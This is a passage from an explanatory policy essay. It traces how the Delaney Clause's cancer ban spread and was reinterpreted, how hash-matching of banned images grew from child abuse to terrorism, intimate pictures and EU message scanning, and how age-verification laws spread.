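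### The copies of 1960 and 1968

Two years later the department itself asked for a matching clause on colour additives. Critics complained that a flat ban took away scientists' judgement. The department's secretary, Arthur Flemming, replied that scientists would decide whether a substance caused cancer in test animals, but that at that point "the limits of judgment have been reached", because nobody knew how to set a safe dose for people. The consumer lawyer James Turner still found this reply convincing four decades later, in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (1998). According to Merrill, Flemming also promised that the FDA would come back to Congress if science ever provided a basis for approving a carcinogenic colour.

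Given what people knew in 1960, extending the rule to dyes was fairly principled. Not knowing the safe dose was as much a problem for dyes as for preservatives, and the public would usually lose less by giving up a dye, which only changes how a product looks. Congress also adjusted the rule for colours that people do not swallow, such as hair dyes. The FDA has to judge these by tests appropriate to their use, so a feeding study doesn't automatically decide whether they are banned.

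Drugs for livestock needed a larger adjustment, because people consume only what is left of them in meat, milk or eggs. Congress had softened the clause for such drugs in 1962, and it kept the softer version in the animal-drug law of 1968. Farmers may use a carcinogenic drug if methods approved by the FDA find no residue of it in the food. In *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, Richard Cooper (1985), a former chief counsel of the FDA, explains the reasoning that a carcinogenic drug does not matter if none of it reaches the plate. But he adds that no chemist can prove a complete absence. Every method has a smallest amount that it can detect, so the FDA had to decide how sensitive the methods must be. During the 1970s it proposed to require methods that could find any residue that would give a consumer a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. In practice, this made the rule depend on a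 risk estimate, which Congress had written it to avoid.

### Better tests made the same words stricter

Chemists' instruments became far more sensitive after the clause became law. Until 1955, chemists usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. FDA researchers found residues of sixty chemicals in 120 food items they analysed between 1980 and 1982, and Merrill calculates that the older methods would probably have missed thirty-nine of them. According to a 1979 government report, chemists could by then measure amounts up to ten million times smaller than in 1930.

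Toxicologists were also finding more carcinogens. In 1957 a scientist at the National Cancer Institute who wanted a ban could name only four direct food additives, eight food colours and three classes of contaminant as likely targets. By 1984, according to the biochemist Bruce Ames, the institute had tested about 200 chemicals over eight years and judged 60 per cent of them carcinogenic. Ames acknowledged that the institute might have picked the most suspicious chemicals, but he thought current policy would be in trouble even if the true proportion was 10 per cent. He also pointed out that many carcinogens occur naturally in food or form when people cook it. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto attributed nearly a third of all cancers to diet but no more than 1 per cent to chemical additives, even with pesticides included.

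The clause therefore became stricter even though its wording did not change. In 1958, the smallest amount of a carcinogen that chemists could detect in food served as an unwritten legal threshold. Each new instrument lowered that threshold, and Congress never decided where it should be.

The FDA avoided some of the ban's consequences by interpreting "additive" narrowly. Polychlorinated biphenyls, a group of industrial chemicals, cause cancer and get into fish through polluted rivers. On a literal reading of the law, they might have counted as food additives, which would have made all contaminated fish illegal. The agency reasoned that the chemicals were not additives because they served no purpose in food.

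### Congress rescues saccharin

No definition could exempt saccharin from the ban. Manufacturers had used this artificial sweetener since the early 1900s, and diabetics particularly valued it, but in the 1970s researchers found that it caused cancer in animals. The FDA had taken cyclamates, another group of sweeteners, off the market in 1969 and suspended its approval of aspartame in 1975, so people who avoided sugar had few alternatives left.

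In 1977 the FDA proposed a ban on saccharin. Congress blocked it and instead required saccharin products to carry a warning that the sweetener caused cancer in laboratory animals. This was levelling down for a single substance, since legislators relaxed the rule where it would have burdened many people and left it in force for every other additive.

The episode also shows that a flat ban can leave a dispute for Congress to settle. Two years later it seemed that nitrite, a common meat preservative, might cause cancer too. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture wanted the option of phasing it out gradually. Turner reports that the attorney general refused, advising that if the agencies found that nitrite was a carcinogen, only Congress could decide whether people could keep using it.

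### Two dyes and a one-in-nineteen-billion risk

The FDA meanwhile moved towards a general exception in small steps, which Cooper follows:

- In 1977 it acted against a plastic soda bottle because traces of a probable carcinogen would migrate into the drink, in amounts too small to detect. An appeals court told the agency in 1979 that it could disregard migration that clearly presented no health concern.
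- In 1980 it allowed lead acetate in a hair dye. Lead causes cancer in animals that eat it, but each application put only half a microgram into the bloodstream, which normally holds 35 micrograms or more.
- In 1982 it announced that a carcinogenic impurity need not disqualify an additive if the additive as a whole had not caused cancer in tests.

Each decision made the next one seem consistent with what the FDA had already allowed. Consistency pressure, which had spread the ban in 1960, was now weakening it. Cooper found it a powerful argument that if the FDA could accept tiny estimated risks from packaging, hair dye and impurities, it should be able to accept them from an additive that was itself a carcinogen. But he thought the FDA should leave this last step to Congress, which had been understood for more than 25 years to have ruled out any such risk.

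In August 1986 the FDA approved Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, two dyes for cosmetics and externally applied drugs, although both had caused cancer in animals. It estimated the highest lifetime risk to a user at one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in 9 million for the red. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had faced those risks, the red dye would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes and the orange dye most probably none. The FDA argued that any agency has an inherent power to ignore trivial matters, which lawyers call *de minimis*.

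Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals, and in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) a federal appeals court in Washington unanimously overturned them. The judges agreed that one might fairly call the risks "trivial", but held that Congress had meant to ban every carcinogenic colour and that a court could not add an exception.

Merrill also objects that a Delaney Clause with the FDA's exception for insignificant risks would have been redundant, because the general safety standard already barred any carcinogen that posed a significant risk. According to Cooper, officials considered but rejected a stricter cut-off, such as one in 100 million, that would have let the clause bar more than the general standard did. On the FDA's own figures, the orange dye would have passed that test and the red dye would have failed it.

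### The pesticide paradox

Pesticides had been subject to a different standard from the beginning. A 1954 law required the government to set limits for residues on raw crops by weighing consumers' health against the need for "an adequate, wholesome, and economical food supply". Congress accepted that farmers had to use some poisons, whereas many additives seemed optional. In 1958 it linked the two systems. A residue that was lawful on the raw crop was also lawful in food made from it, unless processing raised the concentration above the raw limit. In that case, the residue became a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied.

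Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit for a carcinogenic pesticide on fresh grapes was 2 parts per million. Juice containing 1 part per million was lawful. If drying the grapes concentrated the residue to 5 parts per million, the raisins needed a separate approval, which the clause prohibited. Someone who ate a lot of fresh grapes could lawfully consume more of the pesticide than someone who ate a few of the raisins, but the law gave regulators no way to take that into account.

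By the 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was responsible for these limits, and in 1985 it asked the National Research Council to study the clause's effects. In its 1987 report, the council named the problem the "Delaney paradox" and found little sign that Congress had planned the mismatch. Legislators had debated pesticides and additives separately and had inserted the clause in a hurry, so most either missed the inconsistency or tolerated it to accommodate Delaney.

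James Wilson described the practical result in 1996 in Resources, a magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. Manufacturers were applying to sell new pesticides that seemed safer than the old ones and often left smaller residues, but some had caused cancer in animal tests, and the EPA felt unable to approve those. It also couldn't easily withdraw the older products, because it had to prove an "unreasonable risk" to do so, and so the strict rule for new approvals was keeping riskier chemicals in use.

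Turner denies that there was a paradox. He argues that the law set the same limit for raw and processed food, and that a company whose product exceeded the limit could reduce the residue. The makers of the fungicide mancozeb did something close to this when they showed that typical raisins, which processors wash, contained less of it than unprocessed grapes. Turner is right that the clause never banned every trace of a carcinogenic pesticide from processed food, although many newspapers reported that it did. But he also suggests that the EPA could have raised the raw limit until the processed food complied, which would have removed the legal conflict without making anyone's food safer.

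In 1988 the EPA announced that it would treat raw and processed food alike and approve residues with a negligible cancer risk. Environmentalists sued, and in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) another federal appeals court ruled against the agency for much the same reason as in the dye case. The EPA then prepared to withdraw many pesticides. The president of the American Farm Bureau Federation told senators that "the long-awaited Delaney disaster" had begun.

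Congress responded with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which passed the House 417 to 0. The act removed all pesticide residues from the definition of a food additive, so the Delaney Clause no longer applied to them, and set a single standard for them instead.

| Pesticide residue | Standard before 1996 | Standard from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| On raw crops | Risk weighed against the food supply | Reasonable certainty of no harm |
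| In processed food, within the raw limit | Covered by the raw limit | Reasonable certainty of no harm |
| In processed food, above the raw limit | Banned if it caused cancer | Reasonable certainty of no harm |

Legislators explained in a report that, for cancer, the new standard meant a lifetime risk of no more than one in a million. This loosened the law for processed food by replacing a flat ban with a limit on risk. The law became tighter for raw crops, since the EPA lost most of its freedom to trade off health against farm output. Congress also required an extra tenfold margin of safety for infants and children unless data showed that they did not need it. Wilson, in Resources, thought this margin had a weak scientific basis and reported that it had been a concession to win votes for the rest of the bill.

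Several consumer and environmental groups backed the bargain with reservations, but a Vermont group called Food and Water objected that "No Cancer" made "a better rallying cry" than "A Little Bit of Cancer". A separate bill would also have replaced the flat ban that covered additives, colours and animal feed with a negligible-risk standard, but it never came to a committee vote. Congress had therefore made the rules for pesticides consistent with one another, but a pesticide in food now faced a different standard from a dye in the same food.

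### Red No. 3

Red No. 3 is a cherry-red dye that manufacturers have used in sweets, cakes, icings and some medicines. In 1969 the FDA approved it permanently for food and drugs taken by mouth, but only provisionally for cosmetics and externally applied drugs. The agency let the provisional approval end in 1990 because the dye had caused thyroid tumours in rats. The permanent approval stayed in force, so for 35 years American companies could use the dye in food but not in cosmetics.

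In 2022 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, and more than twenty co-petitioners asked the FDA to end the food and drug approvals too. *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, quotes their argument that the agency had "already found that this color additive causes cancer in laboratory animals". This was a very strong legal argument. It was also natural to argue that a dye banned from cosmetics should all the more be banned from food, since people swallow all of the dye in a sweet but very little of what they put on their skin.

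The FDA granted the petition in January 2025, although it rejected almost every suggestion that the dye endangered anyone. According to its order in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, high doses of the dye in male rats raise the level of a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, which then overgrows and can develop tumours. Rodents are much more sensitive to this disturbance than people are, and human studies have not shown that the dye consistently causes it. Researchers found no such cancers in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The FDA put the highest human exposure at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Male rats showed none of the relevant hormone effects at 35.8 milligrams per kilogram a day. The FDA describes this as a 210-fold margin, although the two figures give about 143.

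Commenters said that in 1990 the FDA had lacked adequate evidence that the dye did not damage DNA, but that it now had that evidence. The FDA agreed, but replied that the clause makes no exception for carcinogens that act without damaging DNA. In its public announcement, the FDA (2025) stated that claims of a risk to people "are not supported by the available scientific information". In the order, it also concluded that the dye meets the general standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm. Since 1996 that has been the standard for pesticides, so a pesticide residue with the same test results could apparently have stayed in food.

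The order gave food manufacturers until 15 January 2027 to remove the dye and drug manufacturers until 18 January 2028. An objection automatically suspended the order, but the agency rejected it. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, the rejection ended the suspension and confirmed both dates. In a July 2025 letter, the FDA (2025) encouraged food companies to remove the dye before their deadline.

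Petitioners have since used the clause again. On 9 November 2026 the FDA (2026) withdrew approval for the use of methylene chloride, a solvent that causes cancer in laboratory animals, in the inks that mark fruit and vegetables. The withdrawal takes effect on 11 January 2027. It does not cover decaffeinating coffee, a use of the solvent that the FDA declined to ban in 1985 because it judged the residue safe. In July the FDA (2026) also withdrew approval for the colour Orange B and proposed to do the same for Citrus Red No. 2, but it did so because industry had stopped using them, not because of the clause.

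### The case for a flat ban and the case against it

The dispute over the two dyes of 1986 is the best evidence for a flat ban. The FDA's own food scientists had recommended banning them. Cooper reports that the scientists thought nobody could estimate the risk properly, because the dyes were complex mixtures whose cancer-causing ingredients had not been identified. The cosmetics industry took its case to the White House budget office and the health secretary, and the agency changed course. Merrill adds that the Justice Department reportedly pressed the FDA's commissioner to withdraw his statements that the dyes caused cancer. Under a negligible-risk standard, a court would probably have had to defer to the agency's estimate. The Delaney Clause allowed the judges to reverse the decision without deciding whose estimate was right.

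Turner defends the clause on similar grounds. He thinks it lets scientists determine whether a substance causes cancer and leaves elected legislators to decide how much risk the public should accept. Data on food chemicals were also very scarce for much of the clause's history. In 1984 a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed a list of 8,627 food chemicals and found enough information for a full risk assessment of only 5 per cent. With so little data, regulators might reasonably prefer a rule that doesn't require them to estimate risk. But the committee found no toxicity information for 46 per cent of the chemicals, and regulators cannot apply the clause to a carcinogen that nobody has tested.

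A flat ban is also less resistant to lobbying than it appears. Saccharin's defenders lobbied Congress and won. Officials who disliked the ban could dispute whether a substance was an additive or whether it had caused cancer, and Merrill notes that some observers thought the FDA was slow to call any additive a carcinogen. In the saccharin case, legislators at least made the decision in public and had to answer for it.

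The main argument against the clause is that consistency spread a standard that Congress had set under conditions that soon disappeared. In 1958 carcinogens seemed rare, chemists could not detect small traces, and nobody could estimate the risk at low doses. The standard was therefore a partly arbitrary starting point, which psychologists have found can shape later judgements, and the 1960 and 1968 copies of the clause kept it. Flemming had said that the FDA would return to Congress when the science improved. Instead, the agency tried to reinterpret the law on its own in the 1980s, and two courts stopped regulators from doing so. Congress then fixed the rule only for pesticides.

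Red No. 3 is the clearest example of the drawback of leaving the rest alone. The clause had covered food dyes since 1960, so the FDA was enforcing an old extension and could not lawfully refuse the petition. But the petition relied on a finding from 1990, and the agency no longer believed that finding indicated a danger to people. The clause gave the FDA no discretion to consider alternatives, so it did not ask what reformulating the products would cost. On the FDA's evidence, the ban will prevent few if any cancers. Allowing the dye back into cosmetics would have removed the inconsistency in a way that fitted this evidence better, but no petitioner asked for that, and the clause would probably have prevented it.

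The public may not lose much either. The FDA estimates that food and drug makers use Red No. 3 less widely than other certified dyes, and a change in a cake's colour is a small loss. This may explain why Congress intervened for saccharin and pesticides but not for the dye. Diabetics and farmers could show what a ban would take from them, but few voters are likely to campaign to keep a particular food colour.

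## Matching banned images, from child abuse to terrorism and intimate pictures

While Congress spread the Delaney Clause by copying its wording into new laws, internet companies extended their ban on child abuse images to other material by reusing software. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, a program that recognises copies of known images of child sexual abuse. Companies later used the same method against terrorist videos and intimate pictures shared without consent. European governments are still arguing about how far companies may use it on private messages.

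### How a computer recognises a banned picture

Hash matching detects copies of a known file by comparing short digital fingerprints, called hashes, instead of judging the file's content afresh. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that runs a shared list of hashes, distinguishes two kinds. Cryptographic hashes find exact copies only, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. Perceptual hashes also find near-copies, such as a picture that someone has resized or saved at lower quality. PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes, and so does PDQ, an algorithm that Facebook has published. PDQ works roughly as follows:

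1. The program shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values, which discards colour and fine detail.
2. It summarises the broad pattern of light and dark as 256 numbers.
3. It replaces each number with a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 if it is not. These 256 digits are the hash.
4. It compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their hashes differ.

Resizing a picture hardly affects its broad pattern, so few of the digits change. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 positions, as two random strings would. Facebook suggested treating pictures as copies if they differ in 31 positions or fewer. A higher limit would catch more altered copies but produce more false positives.

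Matching can only find images that someone has listed, so much depends on who compiles the list. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, keeps one of the main lists of child abuse images. An assessor looks at every image and grades its severity, and a second team reviews the grades, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. Assessors check whether the image meets the threshold for criminal classification, as the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025, its *Annual Report 2025* shows.

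Matching works well for child abuse images because they are illegal almost regardless of who shares them or why. Once a trained person has checked an image, nobody needs to consider the context of each copy. Even so, the IWF has made mistakes. In 2008 the IWF blacklisted the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions, as the legal scholar Evelyn Douek recounts in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most people in Britain temporarily could not edit Wikipedia.

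### The same software for a different problem

Farid himself promoted the extension to terrorism. In June 2016 the Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group, unveiled software he had developed for extremist material. The group proposed a system like the one for child abuse images, but social media companies had not committed to using it (Lever, 2016, *Software unveiled to tackle online extremism, violence*). In an interview, Dartmouth's *Farid to Facebook (and Others): Root Out Extremist Content* (2017), Farid argued that the technology that identifies child abuse images can also identify extremist ones. He was right that a computer can recognise a copy of a terrorist video, but that doesn't show that people can agree on which videos to list.

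That second problem worried the companies. Science Friday pointed out at the time that terrorist messages are not illegal as such under American law. According to Douek, executives feared that legitimate speech would end up in a shared database, and one predicted that governments "would all come knocking" once they heard about the database.

The companies gave way within months. After the attacks in Paris and Brussels, European legislators threatened to regulate them. In Washington, two senators had proposed making companies report terrorist activity to the police, and the White House sent the heads of the FBI and the National Security Agency to Silicon Valley. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database. *Tech companies move to target terrorist propaganda online* (Abdollah, 2016) described it as partly an attempt to stop new legislation.

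The companies themselves argued that sharing hashes would be more efficient, since each was already removing terrorist videos and the others would not have to find the same ones again. In their joint statement, which Google published as *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*, they promised to begin with "the most extreme and egregious" material, which was likely to break every company's rules. Each company would review matches under its own policies rather than remove them automatically. The four companies founded GIFCT the following June.

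The original list was also limited to images and videos from entities on a United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. This partly made up for the companies' lack of a legal definition, since the UN had already decided which groups counted. It did not settle whether a person was sharing a group's video to praise or condemn it.

### Christchurch and the widening of the list

In March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. He belonged to no group on the UN list, so a database built around that list had no category for his video. Few people would have defended a rule that covered an Islamic State murder video but not this one.

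GIFCT therefore widened the list in 2019, and again after a review in 2021 that drew on outside experts.

| Stage | What members could add |
|---|---|
| Original list | Images and videos from entities on the UN list |
| 2019 | Recordings that attackers make of their own violence |
| After the 2021 review | Attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda documents and links to listed material |

GIFCT says that expanding the list helps to correct a bias in counterterrorism towards focusing on Islamist extremism. This argument from consistency was sound for the Christchurch video, which could inspire imitators just as Islamic State's videos could. Companies could also match copies of it in the same way. Manifestos are a harder case because journalists and researchers have more reason to quote and share them.

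GIFCT (2025) reported that at the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes. They represented roughly 408,000 distinct items, of which 330,000 were images, 78,000 were videos and 200 were documents. About 91 per cent of the hashes had a label for the type of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Share of labelled hashes |
|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 75.9% |
| Graphic violence | 16.7% |
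| Recruitment and instruction | 5.3% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 2.1% |

In 2016 a Facebook spokeswoman described the targets as recruitment videos and beheading videos. Glorification is now by far the largest category and one of the hardest to define. Some of this material may still come from groups on the UN list, so the figures do not prove that members have lowered their standards, but most entries depend on a judgement about a video's message.

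Around 13 per cent of the hashes relate to particular attacks, chiefly a killing in Udaipur, India, and the Christchurch massacre. The attacks also include shootings at a bank in Kentucky and a high school in Iowa, because GIFCT's emergency procedure covers "mass violence" as well as terrorism. The criteria now extend well beyond the UN list, though those two shootings together account for a tiny fraction of the attack-related hashes.

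GIFCT's membership has also grown, from four founding companies to 33 members at the end of 2024 and 44 by November 2026, according to GIFCT (2026). GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists the AI company Anthropic among the seven that joined in 2025. Not every member uses the database, but each one that does extends the reach of both the database's correct entries and its mistakes.

### Propaganda, news or evidence

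The hash of an Islamic State execution video is the same no matter who posts it or why. A supporter may post the video as propaganda, a television channel may show part of it as news, and a prosecutor may use it to identify the killer. In 2017 the International Criminal Court relied on videos of killings from social media when it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander.

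Douek quotes Brian Fishman, then Facebook's head of counterterrorism, who thought terrorist propaganda differed significantly from child abuse images because academics, activists and journalists might have legitimate reasons to share it. David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, made a similar point about GIFCT. He said child abuse images meet a concrete definition, whereas companies have to make fine legal decisions about what counts as inciting or glorifying terrorism.

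The errors have been serious. The Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses in Syria, has been in a long dispute with YouTube, which Douek says deleted more than 100,000 of its videos. YouTube made those decisions itself, and they may have had nothing to do with the shared database, but they show how easily a company can mistake documentation for propaganda. Governments make such mistakes too. In April 2019 a French police unit told the Internet Archive, a digital library, to remove more than 500 web addresses as terrorist propaganda, including a collection of Grateful Dead recordings and a page of out-of-copyright books.

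### Content cartels and the platforms' reply

Douek calls arrangements like GIFCT "content cartels", meaning that platforms work together to remove material or users without adequate oversight. She mainly objects that outsiders could not see what was in the database, who had added it or how to challenge it. If one company wrongly lists a video, the others may remove it too, and the person who posted it may never learn where the error began. After the Christchurch attack, members announced that they had added more than 800 hashes, but nobody outside could check whether these included legitimate news reports.

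She also thinks each database makes the next one easier to propose. Politicians and researchers have cited the arrangements for child abuse and terrorism when calling for similar cooperation against foreign influence campaigns, deepfakes and hate speech. The definitions become vaguer at each step. Douek adds that companies may find cooperation most attractive in these disputed areas, because a joint decision protects each company from blame.

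But she does not want platforms to stop cooperating. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, became popular with Islamic State's propagandists, and he struggled to moderate posts in Arabic. He could have removed all Arabic text, but joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option. Small companies can't easily build tools like GIFCT's themselves, so a ban on sharing could lead to cruder censorship.

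GIFCT generally defends itself by saying that it shares information and leaves the decisions to its members. It doesn't tell them what to do about a match. They can give feedback on an entry, including disagreement, but by the end of 2024 only about 2 per cent of hashes had any. Most of the feedback was favourable, which might mean that the entries are accurate or that few members have looked closely.

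GIFCT has answered some of the criticism by publishing its criteria and annual statistics. It has also opened its board to companies other than the founders, as a human rights assessment recommended, according to GIFCT's *2025* (2025). But only member companies can use the database, so Douek's central objection still applies. Letting an independent auditor inspect a random sample of entries would partly address it.

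### Intimate pictures

An intimate picture that may be lawful when a couple share it becomes abusive if one of them posts it without the other's consent after they separate. Neither a computer nor a human assessor can see consent in the picture, so StopNCII (for "non-consensual intimate images") lets the person in the picture decide. The British charity SWGfL launched the service with Meta in 2021. An adult selects the picture on their own phone or computer, which calculates its hash. Only the hash goes to StopNCII, so the victim doesn't have to show the picture to a stranger. Participating companies then look for matches and check them against their own rules.

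This extension was more careful than the one to terrorism. Its designers recognised that the original justification did not apply, because the pictures are not illegal in every context, and relied instead on the wishes of the person depicted. The weakness is that nobody checks a picture before its hash joins the list. Someone could submit a picture that is not intimate or shows somebody else, and the companies have to catch this when they review a match.

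In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces these duties. Supporters of the law cited Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate made fake nude pictures of her. Some of the pictures stayed on Snapchat for months, until a senator's office intervened.

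The two-day deadline meets a need, because a picture can spread widely in a few days. But civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people would also use the law against lawful material. The law doesn't require platforms to hear from the person who posted an image, and it protects platforms that remove too much in good faith. A company with so little time to decide will often find it safest to delete. President Trump added to these fears in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

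Ireland's hotline received 862 reports of intimate image abuse in 2025, of which 459 involved confirmed sharing, RTÉ reported. The others were not necessarily false, as some may have been about threats to share a picture. But a system that treated every report as proven would have acted on many that the hotline did not confirm, which suggests why checking matters.

### AI-generated abuse images

The original justification applies only partly to AI-generated images of child abuse. They have hardly any more legitimate use than photographs, but no child need be abused to make them. British law treats the two alike. In 2002, however, the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child, because much of the case for banning the photographs rested on the abuse of a child to make them. American prosecutors can still rely on obscenity law, and images that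 use a real child's face raise different issues.

Matching misses newly generated images because their hashes are not on any list. In 2025 the IWF identified more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos, 14 per cent more than the year before, according to Euronews' *'Infinite violations'* (2026). Once an assessor has confirmed an image, companies can match copies of it, but to catch it the first time they need a classifier to identify what an unfamiliar picture shows. The EU's AI Act instead addresses the apps that make fake nudes.

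Classifiers can flag innocent pictures as abuse, a mistake that matching mostly avoids. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photographs as abuse. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. Matching alone would almost certainly have ignored the photographs because they were on no list.

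### Apple's plan to scan on the phone

Companies had mostly run these checks on their own servers. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photographs before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. The phone would compare each photograph's hash with the hashes of known child abuse images. Apple planned to use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied, to make it harder for any one government to insert other pictures. Its staff would be able to review an account only after about 30 matches.

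Apple's plan searched only for child abuse images, and its safeguards against false positives were unusually strong. Critics objected mainly that the searches could expand. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan, arguing that governments would demand searches for other material, such as political images. Apple promised to refuse. The critics replied that a promise could not bind the company if a government made searching a legal condition of selling phones in its country.

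The danger they described resembles one of Volokh's slippery slope mechanisms, in which a first step makes the second cheaper. Building a scanner for every iPhone is expensive, but adding hashes to its list costs almost nothing. Volokh's equality slippery slope is different because it is driven by resentment of unequal treatment. In October 2021 a group of cryptographers and security researchers concluded that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices.

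Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023, in a letter to a child-safety group, it adopted its critics' argument, warning of a "slippery slope" towards searches for other content and in other messaging systems. Without the scanner, copies of known abuse images that it might have found can remain in people's accounts. In 2024 abuse survivors sued Apple for failing to use the technology. Nobody can know whether governments would have forced Apple to widen its list. Such lists do grow, as the terrorism database did, although its members widened it voluntarily and published the new criteria.

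### The European Union's argument over private messages

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed in 2022 to let authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from reading what its users send, so a scanner would have to run on users' devices, as Apple's would have. Opponents call the proposal "Chat Control", and their resistance has had some effect. In November 2025 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, dropped the explicit obligation to scan, according to a report that Tsai (2025) quotes in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

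The anoni.net community reported in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) that negotiators have since provisionally excluded all end-to-end encrypted content. Companies may already scan unencrypted messages voluntarily under an interim regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026. The remaining dispute is about the permanent rules. In *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (June 2026), Meister described it as a choice between letting companies scan all users and making them scan suspects.

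The site's Chinese-language *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026) summarises a German diplomatic cable of 18 November that shows how far apart the two sides are. At least nine governments want to let companies search for three things, each further from the 2009 method than the last.

| Target | How companies find it | What remains of the original justification |
|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images | Matching against a list | All of it: the images are illegal and a person has checked them |
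| New abuse images | A classifier judges the picture | Part of it: the images are illegal, but nobody has checked them |
| Grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes | Software judges the conversation | Little: the meaning of the words depends on the context |

Some other governments would allow searches for new images but not for grooming, and some would allow searches only for known images. The European Parliament also wants to limit searches to known images, and to allow them only for particular users after prior approval. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Parliament insists on a judge's approval.

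A list of known images can't help a child whose abuser has only just made contact, which is a serious argument for the wider search. France and Hungary refuse to give up grooming detection. Spain's representative pointed out that campaigners had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. Those videos show that abuse goes undetected, but not that software could find it without flagging large numbers of innocent families and teenagers. Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil liberties group, complains that the Commission's own evaluation of voluntary scanning did not clearly establish whether mass scanning is proportionate.

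Nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* by Patrick Breyer (2026), a campaigner and former member of the European Parliament. Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points were still unsettled on 2 December 2026. The negotiators are due to meet again on 8 December. If they fail to agree, the interim regulation will allow companies to keep scanning unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028.

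## Age checks, from pornography sites to social media and chatbots

Age checks control access to material that is lawful for adults, whereas image matching looks for material that people may not share. In January 2023, Louisiana became the first American state to require pornography sites to check ages. Legislatures have since applied similar rules to social media, app stores and AI chatbots. Those services carry far more material that children are entitled to see than pornography sites do, so the original reason for checking ages justifies less of what the rules restrict at each step.

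### How pornography sites came to check ages

In 1968 the US Supreme Court allowed states to stop shops from selling minors sexual material that adults were free to buy. Congress tried twice to extend this rule to the internet and failed (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, 2025). In 1997 the Court struck down a ban on sending minors "indecent" material online, partly because nobody had shown that the available checks stopped children from posing as adults. In 2004 it found that a narrower law probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because parents could instead install filtering software, which would burden adults less and might work better.

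Texas passed its own law in 2023, requiring commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. *Screening Speech* (Easley, 2026) reports that sites that don't comply face fines of up to $10,000 a day. The harm cited was children's exposure to explicit material. The Supreme Court was eventually persuaded by a comparison with shops, because states commonly make sellers check the ages of people who buy such material in person. By August 2025 more than 20 states had laws of this kind.

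### Two doctrines about partial laws

A legislature that starts by requiring age checks on one kind of website will hear complaints that it has ignored the others. How much these complaints matter in an American court depends largely on what the law restricts.

When a law restricts ordinary business, its exemptions hardly matter in court. Oklahoma had barred opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription from an eye doctor or optometrist, but it exempted sellers of ready-made glasses. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) the Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that reform may proceed "one step at a time" and begin with the part of a problem that seems most acute to legislators. This approach removes most of the legal force of consistency pressure. Justice Robert Jackson had warned in 1949, in a case about advertisements on delivery vehicles, that officials who can pick a few targets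 escape the political resistance they would meet if they had to impose the same burden on everybody.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must then prove that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and a court can strike the law down for leaving out speech that poses the same problem. California had banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors, relying on research that linked such games to aggression. But the researcher whose work it cited had found similar effects from cartoons, and the state did not restrict violent cartoons, films or books. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), Justice Antonin Scalia called the law "wildly underinclusive" and thought this alone was enough to defeat it. He also doubted that California considered the games so dangerous, since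 it let children have them whenever a parent, or even an aunt or uncle, approved.

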